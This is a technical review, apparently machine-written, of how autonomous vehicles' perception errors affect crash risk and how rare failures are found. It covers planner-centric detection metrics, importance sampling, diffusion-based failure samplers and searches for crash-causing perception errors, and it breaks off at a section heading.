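Adding a second obstacle made the pedestrian scenario safer, because the vehicle drove more slowly behind the other car. The small difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

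With no failures in 500 independent runs, a lidar setup's true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, so the zeros do not prove that the lidar setups are safe. Testing for much rarer crashes requires other methods. The tests also leave out needless braking, because the models produce no false positives.

### Detection frequency and gaps in detection

For each run, Piazzoni and colleagues plotted the vehicle's closest approach against two measures: the share of time for which the model detected the obstacle while it was within 100 m, and the longest interval without a detection. They did not calculate how well either measure predicts danger, but detection frequency can be a poor predictor, since similar frequencies led to opposite results in the pedestrian scenario.

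For errors that consist only of misses, the longest gap should be the better predictor, because a tracker can often bridge several short gaps but not one long one. But this measure doesn't account for when the gap occurs. In the example at the start of this section, a one-second gap was fatal at 30 m and harmless at 100 m. A more useful measure would give the most weight to gaps that begin just before the last moment when braking could prevent a crash.

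Gaps become more common at long range, where a detector's confidence fluctuates. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025; published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026) shows a detector following a car on a motorway. The detector's confidence stays at 0.90 or more at close range but sometimes drops as low as 0.24 beyond about 70 m. A system that only accepts boxes with confidence above 0.4 would therefore repeatedly lose and recover the car.

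Their measure is the farthest distance at which detection is still reliable:

PCD = max { x : P(y > y₀) > p₀ }

Here x is the distance to the object and y is the box's IoU multiplied by its confidence. The user chooses the required quality y₀ and the required probability p₀. At each distance, the method estimates the mean and spread of y and assumes y is normally distributed. For example, if y has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 at 80 m, it exceeds 0.5 in about 69% of frames. With y₀ = 0.5, 80 m is therefore within the reliable range if p₀ is 0.5, but not if p₀ is 0.9.

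Jiang and colleagues measured real detectors rather than an error model. On a test track in Virginia, they recorded 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 m, in clear weather and in artificial rain. Grounding DINO's reliable distance for detecting the car was much shorter in the rain. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs about 113 m to stop, so a detector that is reliable up to 70 m would be inadequate on a motorway but ample in a town. However, PCD gives only the probability of a good detection at each distance, so it does not distinguish scattered misses from one long gap in detection.

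### Measuring how much the plan changes

A more direct approach is to run a planner on the true list of objects, then on the detector's list, and compare the plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, turned this comparison into a score for detectors. They trained a neural planner on 1.2 million paths driven by cars in nuScenes. It uses a map and the objects detected over the past two seconds to predict where the vehicle will be at a series of future moments. Each prediction is a grid of 0.3 m cells with a probability for each cell.

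Let o\* be the true objects, ô the detector's objects and x the vehicle's position at a time Δ from now. The score is called planning KL-divergence (PKL):

PKL = Σ_Δ KL( p(x_Δ | o\*) ‖ p(x_Δ | ô) )

It is zero for a perfect detector and grows as the predictions move apart. Consider a single future moment and only two possible positions, one if the vehicle keeps going and one if it stops. With the true objects, the planner gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Now suppose the detector reports a car that doesn't exist directly ahead, and the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8. Then

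KL = 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.15

If the false object is instead a pedestrian standing well back on the pavement, the probabilities might become 0.88 and 0.12, which gives a KL divergence of 0.002. Both errors could lower average precision by the same amount.

A similar case produced the worst PKL for MEGVII, a leading detector at the time, on the nuScenes validation data. A false positive just in front of the vehicle made the truck ahead appear to be reversing, so the planner predicted that the vehicle would stop instead of continuing. In MEGVII's best-scoring scene, the vehicle was waiting at a traffic light, and detecting several nonexistent pedestrians made almost no difference.

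Philion and colleagues also removed five vehicles at a time from the true lists. PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast, whereas the nuScenes detection score (NDS) hardly changed. When they placed a false object at each point on a grid, the most harmful positions were mostly along the self-driving vehicle's likely path. The planner had only learned to predict how people drive, and nobody had programmed it to be more sensitive to these errors.

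They then asked people on a crowdsourcing site which of two faulty object lists for the same scene was more dangerous, using 75 scenes on which PKL and NDS disagreed. Respondents agreed with PKL 79% of the time. For this survey they chose the errors by hand, with a 5% chance of missing each object and exactly one false positive per frame. Real detectors may make errors on which the two scores differ less. Some comments also suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task.

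### Measuring the cost of an error

A perception error that changes the plan a lot can do less harm than one that changes it slightly. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) compares a vehicle that makes a long detour around a nonexistent traffic cone with one that swerves slightly and hits a real cone. PKL would give the detour the worse score. PKL also may not register two false cones that the vehicle passes between without changing course, even though they make the planner's choice less clear-cut.

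Their score, TIP, uses the planner's own estimate of how good each action is. Many planners assign a utility U to each possible action, with large penalties for collisions and smaller ones for harsh braking or delay, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Let p be the true state of the world, q the state according to the detector, and a\* the best action given p. For any other action a, the error changes the planner's preference for a\* by

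Δ(a) = [ E_q U(a\*) − E_q U(a) ] − [ E_p U(a\*) − E_p U(a) ]

TIP is the lowest Δ(a) among the actions the planner considers. It is zero if the error never weakens the planner's preference for the best action.

In Li and Yang's worked example, a vehicle 2 m wide is driving down the middle of a road 6 m wide. A cone stands between 2 and 3 m to the left of the centre line, but the detector places it between 0 and 1 m to the left. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the vehicle hits the cone and 0 otherwise. Braking hard to a stop always has a utility of −5.

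| Cone's position | Drive on | Stop | Preference for driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Detected | −10 | −5 | −5 |

The preference falls from 5 to −5, which gives a score of −10, and the vehicle stops for no reason. If the detector had instead placed the cone between 2 and 3 m to the right, the position error would have been 5 m rather than 2 m, but the vehicle would have driven on just as safely and the score would have been zero.

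TIP can also, counterintuitively, score missing a farther object as worse than missing a nearer one. Li and Yang simulated a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s that brakes gently and needs about 30 m to stop. They removed a stationary car 20, 25 or 30 m ahead from the vehicle's object list. TIP gave the miss at 30 m the worst score, because the vehicle could just have stopped if it had detected the car there. At 20 and 25 m, it would have hit the car anyway. PKL gave the miss at 20 m the worst score.

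TIP's ranking would be reasonable if all collisions were equally bad, but slower ones usually do less harm. Braking at 4 m/s² over 20 m would slow this vehicle from 14 to about 6 m/s before the impact, or to a slightly higher speed if the brakes took time to build up. Detecting the car at 20 m could therefore save a life, but the score reflects this only if the planner's utility depends on the speed of impact.

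Li and Yang tested TIP with both artificial noise and a real lidar detector. The detector's NDS tended to rise throughout 15 rounds of training, but neither PKL nor TIP improved much after the seventh. The later training may have mostly improved the detection of objects that hardly affect driving. When TIP and PKL disagreed about which of two scenes had the worse error, ten human drivers sided with TIP only 61% of the time, compared with 82% when TIP and NDS disagreed.

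### Scores that depend on one planner

PKL and TIP both measure the effect of an error on a particular planner, so the same detector can score differently with another planner. Li and Yang accept this and advise comparing only scores computed with the same, thoroughly tested planner. A company developing one vehicle may want scores specific to its planner, though it has to recalculate them whenever it changes the planner. This dependence is a bigger problem for a public ranking of detectors.

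A more serious difficulty is that a bad planner can make a bad detector look good. If a planner ignored pedestrians, a detector could miss every one of them without affecting the detector's PKL. The planner used to compute PKL is also fairly inaccurate. On average, its most likely position was 1.27 m from where the human driver went, and Philion and colleagues claim only that it is good enough for its predictions to reflect the errors that matter.

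TIP needs a planner that assigns each action a utility, or at least a probability to use instead. Both scores also have the limits of an open-loop test, because they cover only the few seconds after a single moment.

### Errors chosen by hand

The SVL tests used error distributions learned from a detector, while *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* used noise set by hand. Setting errors by hand lets a tester vary one kind at a time and include kinds that a fitted model cannot produce, but the results do not show how often the vehicle would encounter those errors.

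The largest recent example is *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026), which used 18,356 simulations of a vehicle crossing a junction without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h, and a simple controller looks for a gap between them. About half of the runs were a baseline with ordinary sensor noise, and about 1% of those ended in a collision. In the other runs, the researchers could add one of six kinds of error to the object list.

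| Error | How it changes the object list | Collision odds compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One car disappears | 5.2 |
| Blind region | All cars within a 40–60° sector disappear | 4.9 |
| Angular drift | All positions rotate by 5–25° | 2.5 |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist appears | 2.2 |
| Latency | The list arrives 0.29 or 0.58 s late | 1.8 |
| Linear drift | All distances to the junction change by the same factor | 1.5 (not significant) |

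The ranking depends heavily on the settings and on which car is affected. A delay of 0.29 s had no significant effect on the odds of a collision, while one of 0.58 s tripled them. Rotating the positions 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but no rotation to the left made a significant difference. Missed or phantom detections involving the first car raised the odds about sixfold, while those involving the third lowered them to a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of the scenario and warn that the figures apply only to this junction and controller.

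They also compared intermittent errors, which the program switched on or off at random every 14.5 ms, with permanent ones, which lasted for a whole run. Intermittent errors raised the collision odds 2.3-fold and permanent ones 3.9-fold. The 3.9-fold figure understates the danger of a permanent error, because only about 18% of the runs in that group contained one. The program added an error at random, with a single draw per run and a probability between 1% and 50%. If the error-free runs crashed at the baseline rate, roughly a fifth of the affected runs ended in a collision.

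The same arithmetic casts doubt on the study's other safety measure, the smallest distance between the vehicle and a crossing car. This distance averaged 8.62 m in the baseline and 1.73 m less in the permanent group. If the affected 18% of runs caused the whole reduction, their average distance would have to fall by about 9.5 m, which is impossible from 8.62 m. Something else must have differed between the baseline and the other runs. The collision results look more trustworthy, because the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline when the probability of an error was only 1% or 5%.

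### When misses make driving unstable

Simulations can test only a limited number of cases, but control theory can sometimes prove whether a vehicle will stay near its intended position despite perception errors. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this for a vehicle following another car in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*. Their error model combines Gaussian noise, a bias of limited size, and a Markov chain that switches between detections and misses.

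Let x be the deviation from the intended distance and relative speed. Without noise and bias, each step multiplies x by a matrix Aᵢ, where i says whether the detector has found the car ahead. The expected squared deviation stays bounded if there are positive definite matrices Pᵢ such that, for each i,

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ Aᵢᵀ Pⱼ Aᵢ − Pᵢ < 0

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of switching from state i to state j, and "< 0" means that the matrix is negative definite. The condition contains the switching probabilities but not the noise or the bias. These affect how far the vehicle typically strays, but not whether the deviation grows without limit.

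A case with a single number instead of matrices makes this easier to follow. Suppose the deviation shrinks by 10% in each step with a detection and grows by 10% in each step without one. If a fraction m of steps are misses, independent of one another, the condition becomes

0.81 (1 − m) + 1.21 m < 1

which holds as long as m is below 47.5%. If each step also adds noise with variance s², the mean squared deviation settles at about 7s² when 10% of steps are misses and at about 33s² when 40% are. The same noise therefore does more harm when misses are common.

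*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar analysis, without the bias term, to develop a method for designing a controller. The paper compares the resulting controller with a standard car-following formula, a rule-based controller and a learned one. When the car ahead went undetected 11% of the time, all four kept the following distance under control, though with different accuracy. When it went undetected 43% of the time and also kept changing speed, only the new controller succeeded. The others failed, with collisions within the first few seconds. Detection gaps averaged 0.25 s in both tests, so the car went undetected more of the time in the second test because the gaps were more frequent.

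Yan and colleagues chose all the error rates by hand in both papers, and they list the need to know these rates in advance as a limitation. Their controller also uses information that a real planner may lack. When the detector misses a car, the controller stops using the distance and relies on an estimate of relative speed, which remains available throughout. This switch requires information that the car is there and that the detector has missed it. A planner that receives an object list without the car may treat the road as clear.

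## How are very rare crashes found and their probability estimated?

Piazzoni and colleagues' lidar model caused no dangerous approach in 500 runs, which still left room for a failure rate of 0.6%. For much rarer crashes, this kind of plain random sampling (Monte Carlo sampling) needs far too many runs. If N independent runs produce k crashes, the estimated crash probability is k/N. Its relative error, the standard error divided by the true probability μ, is

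√((1 − μ) / (Nμ)) ≈ 1 / √(Nμ)

Nμ is the expected number of crashes, so a relative error of 1% requires about 10,000 crashes. If one run in a million ends in a crash, that means 10 billion runs, as Innes and Ramamoorthy point out. Sadeghi and colleagues' surrogate takes 0.087 s per simulation step. At that speed, one computer would need about 2,800 years for 10 billion runs of 100 steps. Accepting an error of 10% would reduce this to about 28 years.

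### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes crashes common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let p(τ) be the probability of a run τ under the error model. The tester draws runs from a different distribution q(τ), the proposal, under which crashes are frequent. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

μ = Σ_τ 1{crash} p(τ) = Σ_τ 1{crash} · [p(τ) / q(τ)] · q(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over runs from q, so N such runs give the estimate

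μ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{run i crashes} · w(τᵢ), with w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ)

If the proposal produces a certain run 1,000 times as often as the error model would, that run is counted as a thousandth of a run. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every crash that the error model can.

For example, suppose the vehicle crashes if the detector misses a pedestrian in three frames in a row, and each miss has an independent probability of 1%. The crash probability is then one in a million. With a proposal that raises the probability of a miss to 80% per frame, 51% of the runs crash, and each crash has the weight (0.01 / 0.8)³ ≈ 1.95 × 10⁻⁶. The average weight over all runs, counting runs without a crash as zero, is again one in a million, but reaching a relative error of 1% now takes about 9,500 runs instead of 10 billion.

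The ideal proposal would produce only crashes, each in proportion to its probability under the error model:

q\*(τ) = 1{crash} · p(τ) / μ

Every run would then have the weight μ, and a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing q\* requires knowing μ, so practical methods approximate q\* in stages.

### Learning when a miss is dangerous

Innes and Ramamoorthy developed such a method for missed detections and tried it in CARLA. The test car starts 15 m behind another car and follows it at 70 km/h until the car in front stops abruptly. The planner makes an emergency stop if the detector reports an obstacle within 10 m. A run has 100 steps of 0.05 s and counts as a crash if the gap, measured from the windscreen camera, falls below 2 m.

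Only detection is random in this test. Let f be the probability of detection in a given frame under the error model, and q the probability under the proposal. The weight of a run is the product, over its frames, of f / q for each detection and (1 − f) / (1 − q) for each miss.

The error model uses 14 inputs, but the proposal is a small neural network with only one, the distance between the cars. This is enough for it to learn when a miss is dangerous. Extra misses at a safe distance do nothing to cause a crash, and they make the run much less probable under the error model. The method works as follows:

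1. Train the proposal on 100 runs from the error model, so that it starts with realistic detection rates.
2. Draw 100 runs from the proposal and rank them by how dangerous they were, for instance by the smallest gap between the cars.
3. Keep the most dangerous 5% or fewer. If more runs than that crash, keep all the crashes.
4. Adjust the network to make the detections and misses in those runs more likely. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten stages.
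5. Draw 100 final runs and calculate μ̂.

The moving threshold in step 3 comes from the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for rare events. If the method kept only crashes from the start, the first batch would almost certainly contain none, and the network would have nothing to learn from.

Step 4 minimises the following sum over the kept runs:

−Σᵢ wᵢ^α Σₜ log q(detection or miss in frame t of run i)

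With α = 1, this is the usual way to fit a proposal to q\*. But a product of 100 ratios can vary enormously. If two of the kept runs have weights of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³⁵, the less probable run would have almost no influence on training, even if it contained the long chain of misses needed to reach the next threshold. Innes and Ramamoorthy set α = 0.1, which reduces the ratio between these weights from 10³⁰ to 1,000. The final estimate uses the full weights, so the smoothing can make the proposal less efficient but doesn't bias the result.

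### The braking test

The target detector was YOLO, trained on KITTI images. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared their sampler with plain sampling and with a proposal that sets the chance of detecting the other car to 50% at every distance. They ran each method ten times. The last column gives the average negative log-likelihood of the crashes under the error model, so a lower number means more probable crashes.

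| Method | Crashes | Estimated probability (standard error) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | – |
| Fixed 50% detection | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ (0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸) | 200 |
| Fixed 50% detection | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ (2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴) | 178 |
| Adaptive sampler | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ (3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵) | 41.6 |

The fixed 50% rate produces more crashes than the adaptive sampler, but its crashes are much less likely under the error model. The car goes undetected in about half of all frames, including those in which a miss makes no difference. If a single miss has a probability of 2% under the error model, a negative log-likelihood of 200 corresponds to about 51 misses, and one of 41.6 to about 11. Most of the true crash probability comes from crashes with only the misses needed to cause them, and a fixed 50% rate would produce any particular one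 of these patterns about once in 10³⁰ runs.

A typical crash from the 50% proposal has a weight of around 10⁻⁵⁷. The estimate is more than a billion times as large, so nearly all of it must come from a few runs with unusually few misses. With 1,000 runs instead of 100, the sample includes slightly more probable crashes, and the estimate rises 18,000-fold. The standard error does not reveal this problem. With 100 runs, it is only 18% of the estimate, even though the estimate is some 33 orders of magnitude below the adaptive sampler's.

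The adaptive sampler learned to leave the detection rate at 98–99.9% while the cars were a safe distance apart and to lower it as they came close enough for a miss to cause a crash. Its estimate is still rough, with a standard error of 76%. Two other ways of ranking the runs, which account for how long the cars stay close, gave estimates of 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody can check these figures by plain sampling, which would need about 200 trillion runs to produce a single crash.

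### Checking the estimates

Estimates of less extreme probabilities can be checked against plain simulation. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested their method on four systems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000, which they had measured with 10 million plain runs each. In one system, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian at a crossing, and the sampler controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the perceived position and speed. Their proposal distribution, like that of Innes and Ramamoorthy, depends on the current state. With 50,000 runs, the average error of their estimates was between 6% and 18%, depending on the system.

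A cross-entropy method that ignored the state did worse. For a pendulum that can fall to either side, it found only falls to one side and underestimated the failure probability by 54%. The spread over ten trials was only 5 percentage points, so a small spread again did not indicate a correct estimate.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs. The guarantee limits sampling error but does not account for errors in p, the distribution meant to describe the detector.

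### When misses persist

Innes and Ramamoorthy's error model has no memory from one frame to the next, and its inputs explain only part of the detector's behaviour. Its cross-entropy loss on unseen KITTI objects was 0.226, compared with 0.260 for a model that assumes a constant detection rate. Some of the unexplained variation probably persists from frame to frame on the road.

Take again their example of a detector that misses 1% of images and causes a crash if it misses 20 in a row, or one second of driving at 20 images per second. With independent misses, the probability was 10⁻⁴⁰. Now suppose that the misses follow a Markov chain in which each continues into the next frame with a probability of 0.9. The overall miss rate stays at 1% if a new gap begins after 0.1% of detections, but the probability of 20 misses in a row becomes

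0.01 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.0014

The table shows how this probability depends on persistence for a detector that always misses 1% of images.

| Chance that a miss continues | Average gap | Probability of 20 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.05 s | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 50% | 0.1 s | 1 in 52 million |
| 70% | 0.17 s | 1 in 88,000 |
| 90% | 0.5 s | 1 in 740 |
| 99% | 5 s | 1 in 121 |

The probability could be anywhere from zero to 1% for the same overall miss rate. It would be 1% if the detector never found 1% of cars and always found the rest, and zero if the detector always recovered within two frames.

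Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a learned detector's mistakes will tend to persist because it should respond consistently to nearly identical inputs. In one KITTI recording, their lidar detector lost a distant car for three frames. A tracker that assumed independent misses with a probability of 5% each would have lowered its estimated probability that the car existed from 99.9% to 11%. They calculate that allowing for persistence would have kept it at 87.5%. This made little difference to average tracking accuracy, which rose from 86.4% to 86.6% with their best detector. However, an average over all frames hardly reflects the rare long gaps that cause crashes. In a car-following test in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, raising the detection rate above about 75% did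 not reduce collisions further, and the length of the gaps had a much stronger effect.

Modern detectors can miss the same object for many consecutive frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording in which BEVFusion, a camera-lidar detector, missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for about 16 s, or 160 frames. BEVFusion missed 44% of all cars in that dataset, so if misses were independent from frame to frame, the probability of such a gap would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. In a nuScenes scene, it missed the car directly ahead for 38 annotated frames, or 19 s.

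These cases were selected, so they don't show how often long gaps occur. Kaul and colleagues also count a box more than 2 m from the true position as a miss, although a planner might still brake for it. In the 16-second case, both vehicles slowed down and stopped. A stationary scene gives the detector almost the same input in every frame, which makes a long gap more likely but less dangerous.

A tracker also helps much less when misses persist from frame to frame. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses are independent and occur in 1% of frames, the tracker lowers the crash probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁸. If each miss has a 0.9 probability of continuing into the next frame, the tracker lowers the crash probability only from 0.66% to 0.25%.

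A crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is therefore a property of the error model and should not be quoted as a vehicle's crash rate. In the braking test, eleven misses in a row at a 2% miss rate have a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ if they are independent, and 0.7% if each miss is followed by another with a probability of 0.9. Errors in the miss rate matter much less, but a rate of 4% instead of 2% would still make eleven independent misses about 2,000 times as likely. Innes and Ramamoorthy state that their method assumes a well-calibrated error model, but a model can have the right miss rate in every situation and still produce runs of misses of the wrong length.

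Work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, has addressed this problem. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends assuming, unless there are strong arguments against it, that errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together. *The missing link* (2021) asks developers to write down how they derive the probability of a dangerous sequence from error rates in single frames. The formula can differ between conditions because rain, for example, may interfere with many frames in a row.

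Importance sampling doesn't require errors to be independent between frames. If they depend on the previous frame, each factor in the weight uses the probability of a detection or miss given that frame. When errors strongly persist, importance sampling may not be necessary, because plain sampling could measure a crash probability of 0.0014 to within 10% in about 74,000 runs.

### Diffusion models for failures

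Other methods look for sequences of position and velocity errors rather than missed detections. A sequence of 24 steps, with errors in two position and two velocity coordinates at each step, has 96 numbers, and very different combinations can cause a crash. Optimisation tends to converge on one of them. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) instead train a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to turn random numbers into realistic error sequences in many small steps.

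DiFS starts with error sequences sampled from an assumed distribution p. The tester simulates each one and records a safety measure, such as the smallest distance between the vehicles. The tester then trains the diffusion model on the more dangerous sequences, typically half of them, and the distance each produced. Next, the tester uses the model to generate sequences with smaller distances, simulates those, lowers the distance threshold and trains the model again, repeating this until the threshold corresponds to a collision. The aim is to generate crashes in proportion to their probability under p. This would show which kinds of crash are most likely, but not the total crash probability μ, which requires a further calculation.

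Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended DiFS to varying starting positions at a junction. The vehicle arrives from the south and meets one other car, which can come from any of the four roads. A simple car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, controls both cars. For reference, they ran plain sampling on a computer cluster for three weeks. The last two columns show how often the sequences from each trained sampler led to a crash.

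| Other car from | Crashes in plain sampling | Crash probability | Diffusion model | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1,028 in 707 million runs | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% | 0% |
| West | 1,083 in 50 million | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| East | 1,017 in 11 million | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| North | 1,892 in 2.5 million | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% | 1.3% |

The diffusion model is most useful for the rarest crashes. When the other car comes from the south, the model produces crashes about 150,000 times as often as plain sampling. When the car comes from the north, it produces them only six times as often, after 90 hours of training on one graphics card. Its main advantage over the cross-entropy method is that it finds more varied crashes. A score from 0 to 1 measures how much of the variety in the reference crashes a sampler reproduces. The diffusion model scored between 0.43 and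 0.90, while the cross-entropy method scored between 0.24 and 0.48 in the three cases where it found any crashes.

Wang and colleagues used Gaussian noise, independent from step to step, rather than fitting the errors to a detector as Innes and Ramamoorthy did. They chose the size of the noise so that failures would be reasonably frequent. The probabilities in the table are therefore useful for comparing samplers but do not describe a real vehicle.

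In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) made the sampler fast enough to use while driving by compressing its 1,000 steps into one. This cut the time to generate 1,000 sequences from 25 s to 0.28 s. A planner that used these sequences to avoid possible collisions crashed in 11 of 130,000 simulated runs, compared with 29 for the Intelligent Driver Model. However, both planners failed to reach their destination in the time allowed in about 86% of runs. The faster sampler also reproduced less of the variety of crashes, scoring 0.20 instead of 0.90 for cars from the north.

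### A commercial truck

Simple planners such as the Intelligent Driver Model crash much more easily than commercial ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) tested the planner of an automated truck from Torc Robotics. In the test scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway, and the simulator adds an error to the car's perceived position at every step. With plain sampling, the Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1% of runs, and Torc's planner in none.

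DiFS was compared with adaptive stress testing (AST), in which a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the position error at each step. The agent's reward is the log-probability of that error, so less probable errors earn a lower reward. If the run ends without a collision, the agent receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. The agent therefore searches for the most probable way to cause a collision. Each method was trained on 1,000 runs before the test.

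| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of collisions | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

AST needs far less computation per collision, but its collisions are much less probable and follow a similar pattern. The errors have to shift the car's perceived position to the left to cause a collision, but the agent first shifted it to the right, which served no purpose. AST's collision rate ranged from 45% to 96% in trials with different penalties for ending a run without a collision, so it measures how well the search works rather than how safe the truck is. DiFS found only nine collisions. Warner and colleagues attribute five to the planner and consider the other four unavoidable, because avoiding them would have required braking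 harder than 7 m/s².

Warner and colleagues looked for patterns in the failures using principal component analysis, which summarises many sequences by the few directions in which they vary most. The AST collisions fell into three groups, and a typical error sequence from each group caused collisions again in every scenario they tried.

They did not fit the error distribution to a detector either, but chose a Gaussian whose standard deviation grows with distance. For a car 50 m ahead in the next lane, it is 2 m lengthways and about 0.2 m sideways. They treat this distribution as an upper bound on the errors that a perception system is allowed to make. They argue that if the real system meets this requirement, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. They therefore do not need to measure the real errors, and the results apply to any sensor that meets the requirement.

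The argument works for the size of the errors but not for their duration. Suppose a collision requires the car's perceived position to be off by more than one standard deviation to the left for 20 steps. If the errors are independent from step to step, the probability is 0.16²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶. If a badly aligned sensor makes the same error throughout a run, the probability is 0.16, although the distribution of errors in any single step is the same in both cases. The distribution also covers only errors in position and leaves out vehicles the detector misses. A requirement meant to guarantee safety would have to limit how long errors last and how often the detector loses a vehicle.

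## How can failures be searched for when the planner is a black box?

A tester can search directly for errors that cause a crash instead of estimating the probability of one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. For all three, the system can be a black box, meaning its inner workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. The tester only needs to run it and observe what happens.

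*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi et al., 2023) adds a condition to falsification by searching for the errors with the highest detection score that still make the planner break a driving rule. A detector that made these errors would score very well on a benchmark, but the vehicle would still crash.

### The goal

Let y be the sequence of true scenes during a drive and ŷ the sequence of object lists that the planner receives. The score m(ŷ, y) rates the perception over the whole drive and equals 1 if it is perfect. For a rollout τ, r(τ) measures how well the vehicle kept to a driving rule and is negative if it broke the rule. For collisions, r can be based on the closest distance to another vehicle. The search problem is then

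maximise m(ŷ, y) such that r(τ) < 0

The errors consist of a two-dimensional position offset, a heading offset and a switch that can remove the vehicle from the list, for each vehicle at each time step. A drive with 400 vehicle-frames (one vehicle in one frame) therefore has 1,600 numbers to set, too many to try every combination. Because the search is incomplete, it gives only a lower bound on the highest score at which a crash can occur. Finding a crash with a score of 0.98 proves that this score does not guarantee safety, but failing to find one does not prove that it does.

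Sadeghi and colleagues used two scores. One is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), computed for cars only. NDS takes no account of whether the misses are scattered or consecutive, so their other score, NDS-t, adds a penalty for long gaps:

NDS-t = ½ × [NDS + (1 − longest gap)]

The longest gap is the largest share of any vehicle's track that is missing without interruption. Suppose a detector misses a car in 20 of 100 frames and has an NDS of 0.90. NDS-t is 0.85 if the missed frames are consecutive and 0.945 if they are all isolated.

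The tracking benchmark of Caesar and colleagues already had a similar measure, the longest gap duration, which is in seconds and averaged over all tracks. NDS-t uses only the worst track and measures the gap as a share of that track's duration. A one-second gap therefore lowers NDS-t by 0.05 if the track lasts 10 s and by 0.01 if it lasts 50 s, though the gap may be equally dangerous in both cases.

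### Dropping a vehicle, then shortening the gap

The search starts with errors that are almost certain to cause a crash:

1. Simulate the drive with perfect perception.
2. For each of the other vehicles, repeat the drive with that vehicle missing from start to finish. Keep the vehicles whose absence causes a collision.
3. For each of these, find the latest time at which the gap can begin and still cause a collision.
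4. Find the earliest time at which the gap can end and still cause a collision.

Steps 3 and 4 use bisection, which halves the range of possible times with each trial. Suppose a drive lasts 16 s. A gap that begins at 8 s causes a crash, but gaps that begin at 12 s or 10 s do not, so the start is set to 8 s. The end must then lie between 8 and 16 s. Ending the gap at 12 s still causes a crash, ending it at 10 s does not, and ending it at 11 s does. The result is a gap from 8 to 11 s, found in seven runs after the one with perfect perception. (The paper's formula for this step is inverted and would drop the vehicle at all times except during the gap, but the description in words is correct.)

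Sadeghi and colleagues allowed at most three trials for each bisection. In this example, the gap could have started up to 2 s later, so some of the improvement that followed may come from shortening the gap further.

Bisection also assumes that a longer gap is never safer than a shorter one. This can be wrong at a junction, where a vehicle that loses sight of an oncoming car earlier may set off earlier and cross before the car arrives. Step 2 removes one vehicle at a time, so it cannot find a crash that happens only when two vehicles are missing together.

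### Restoring detections at random

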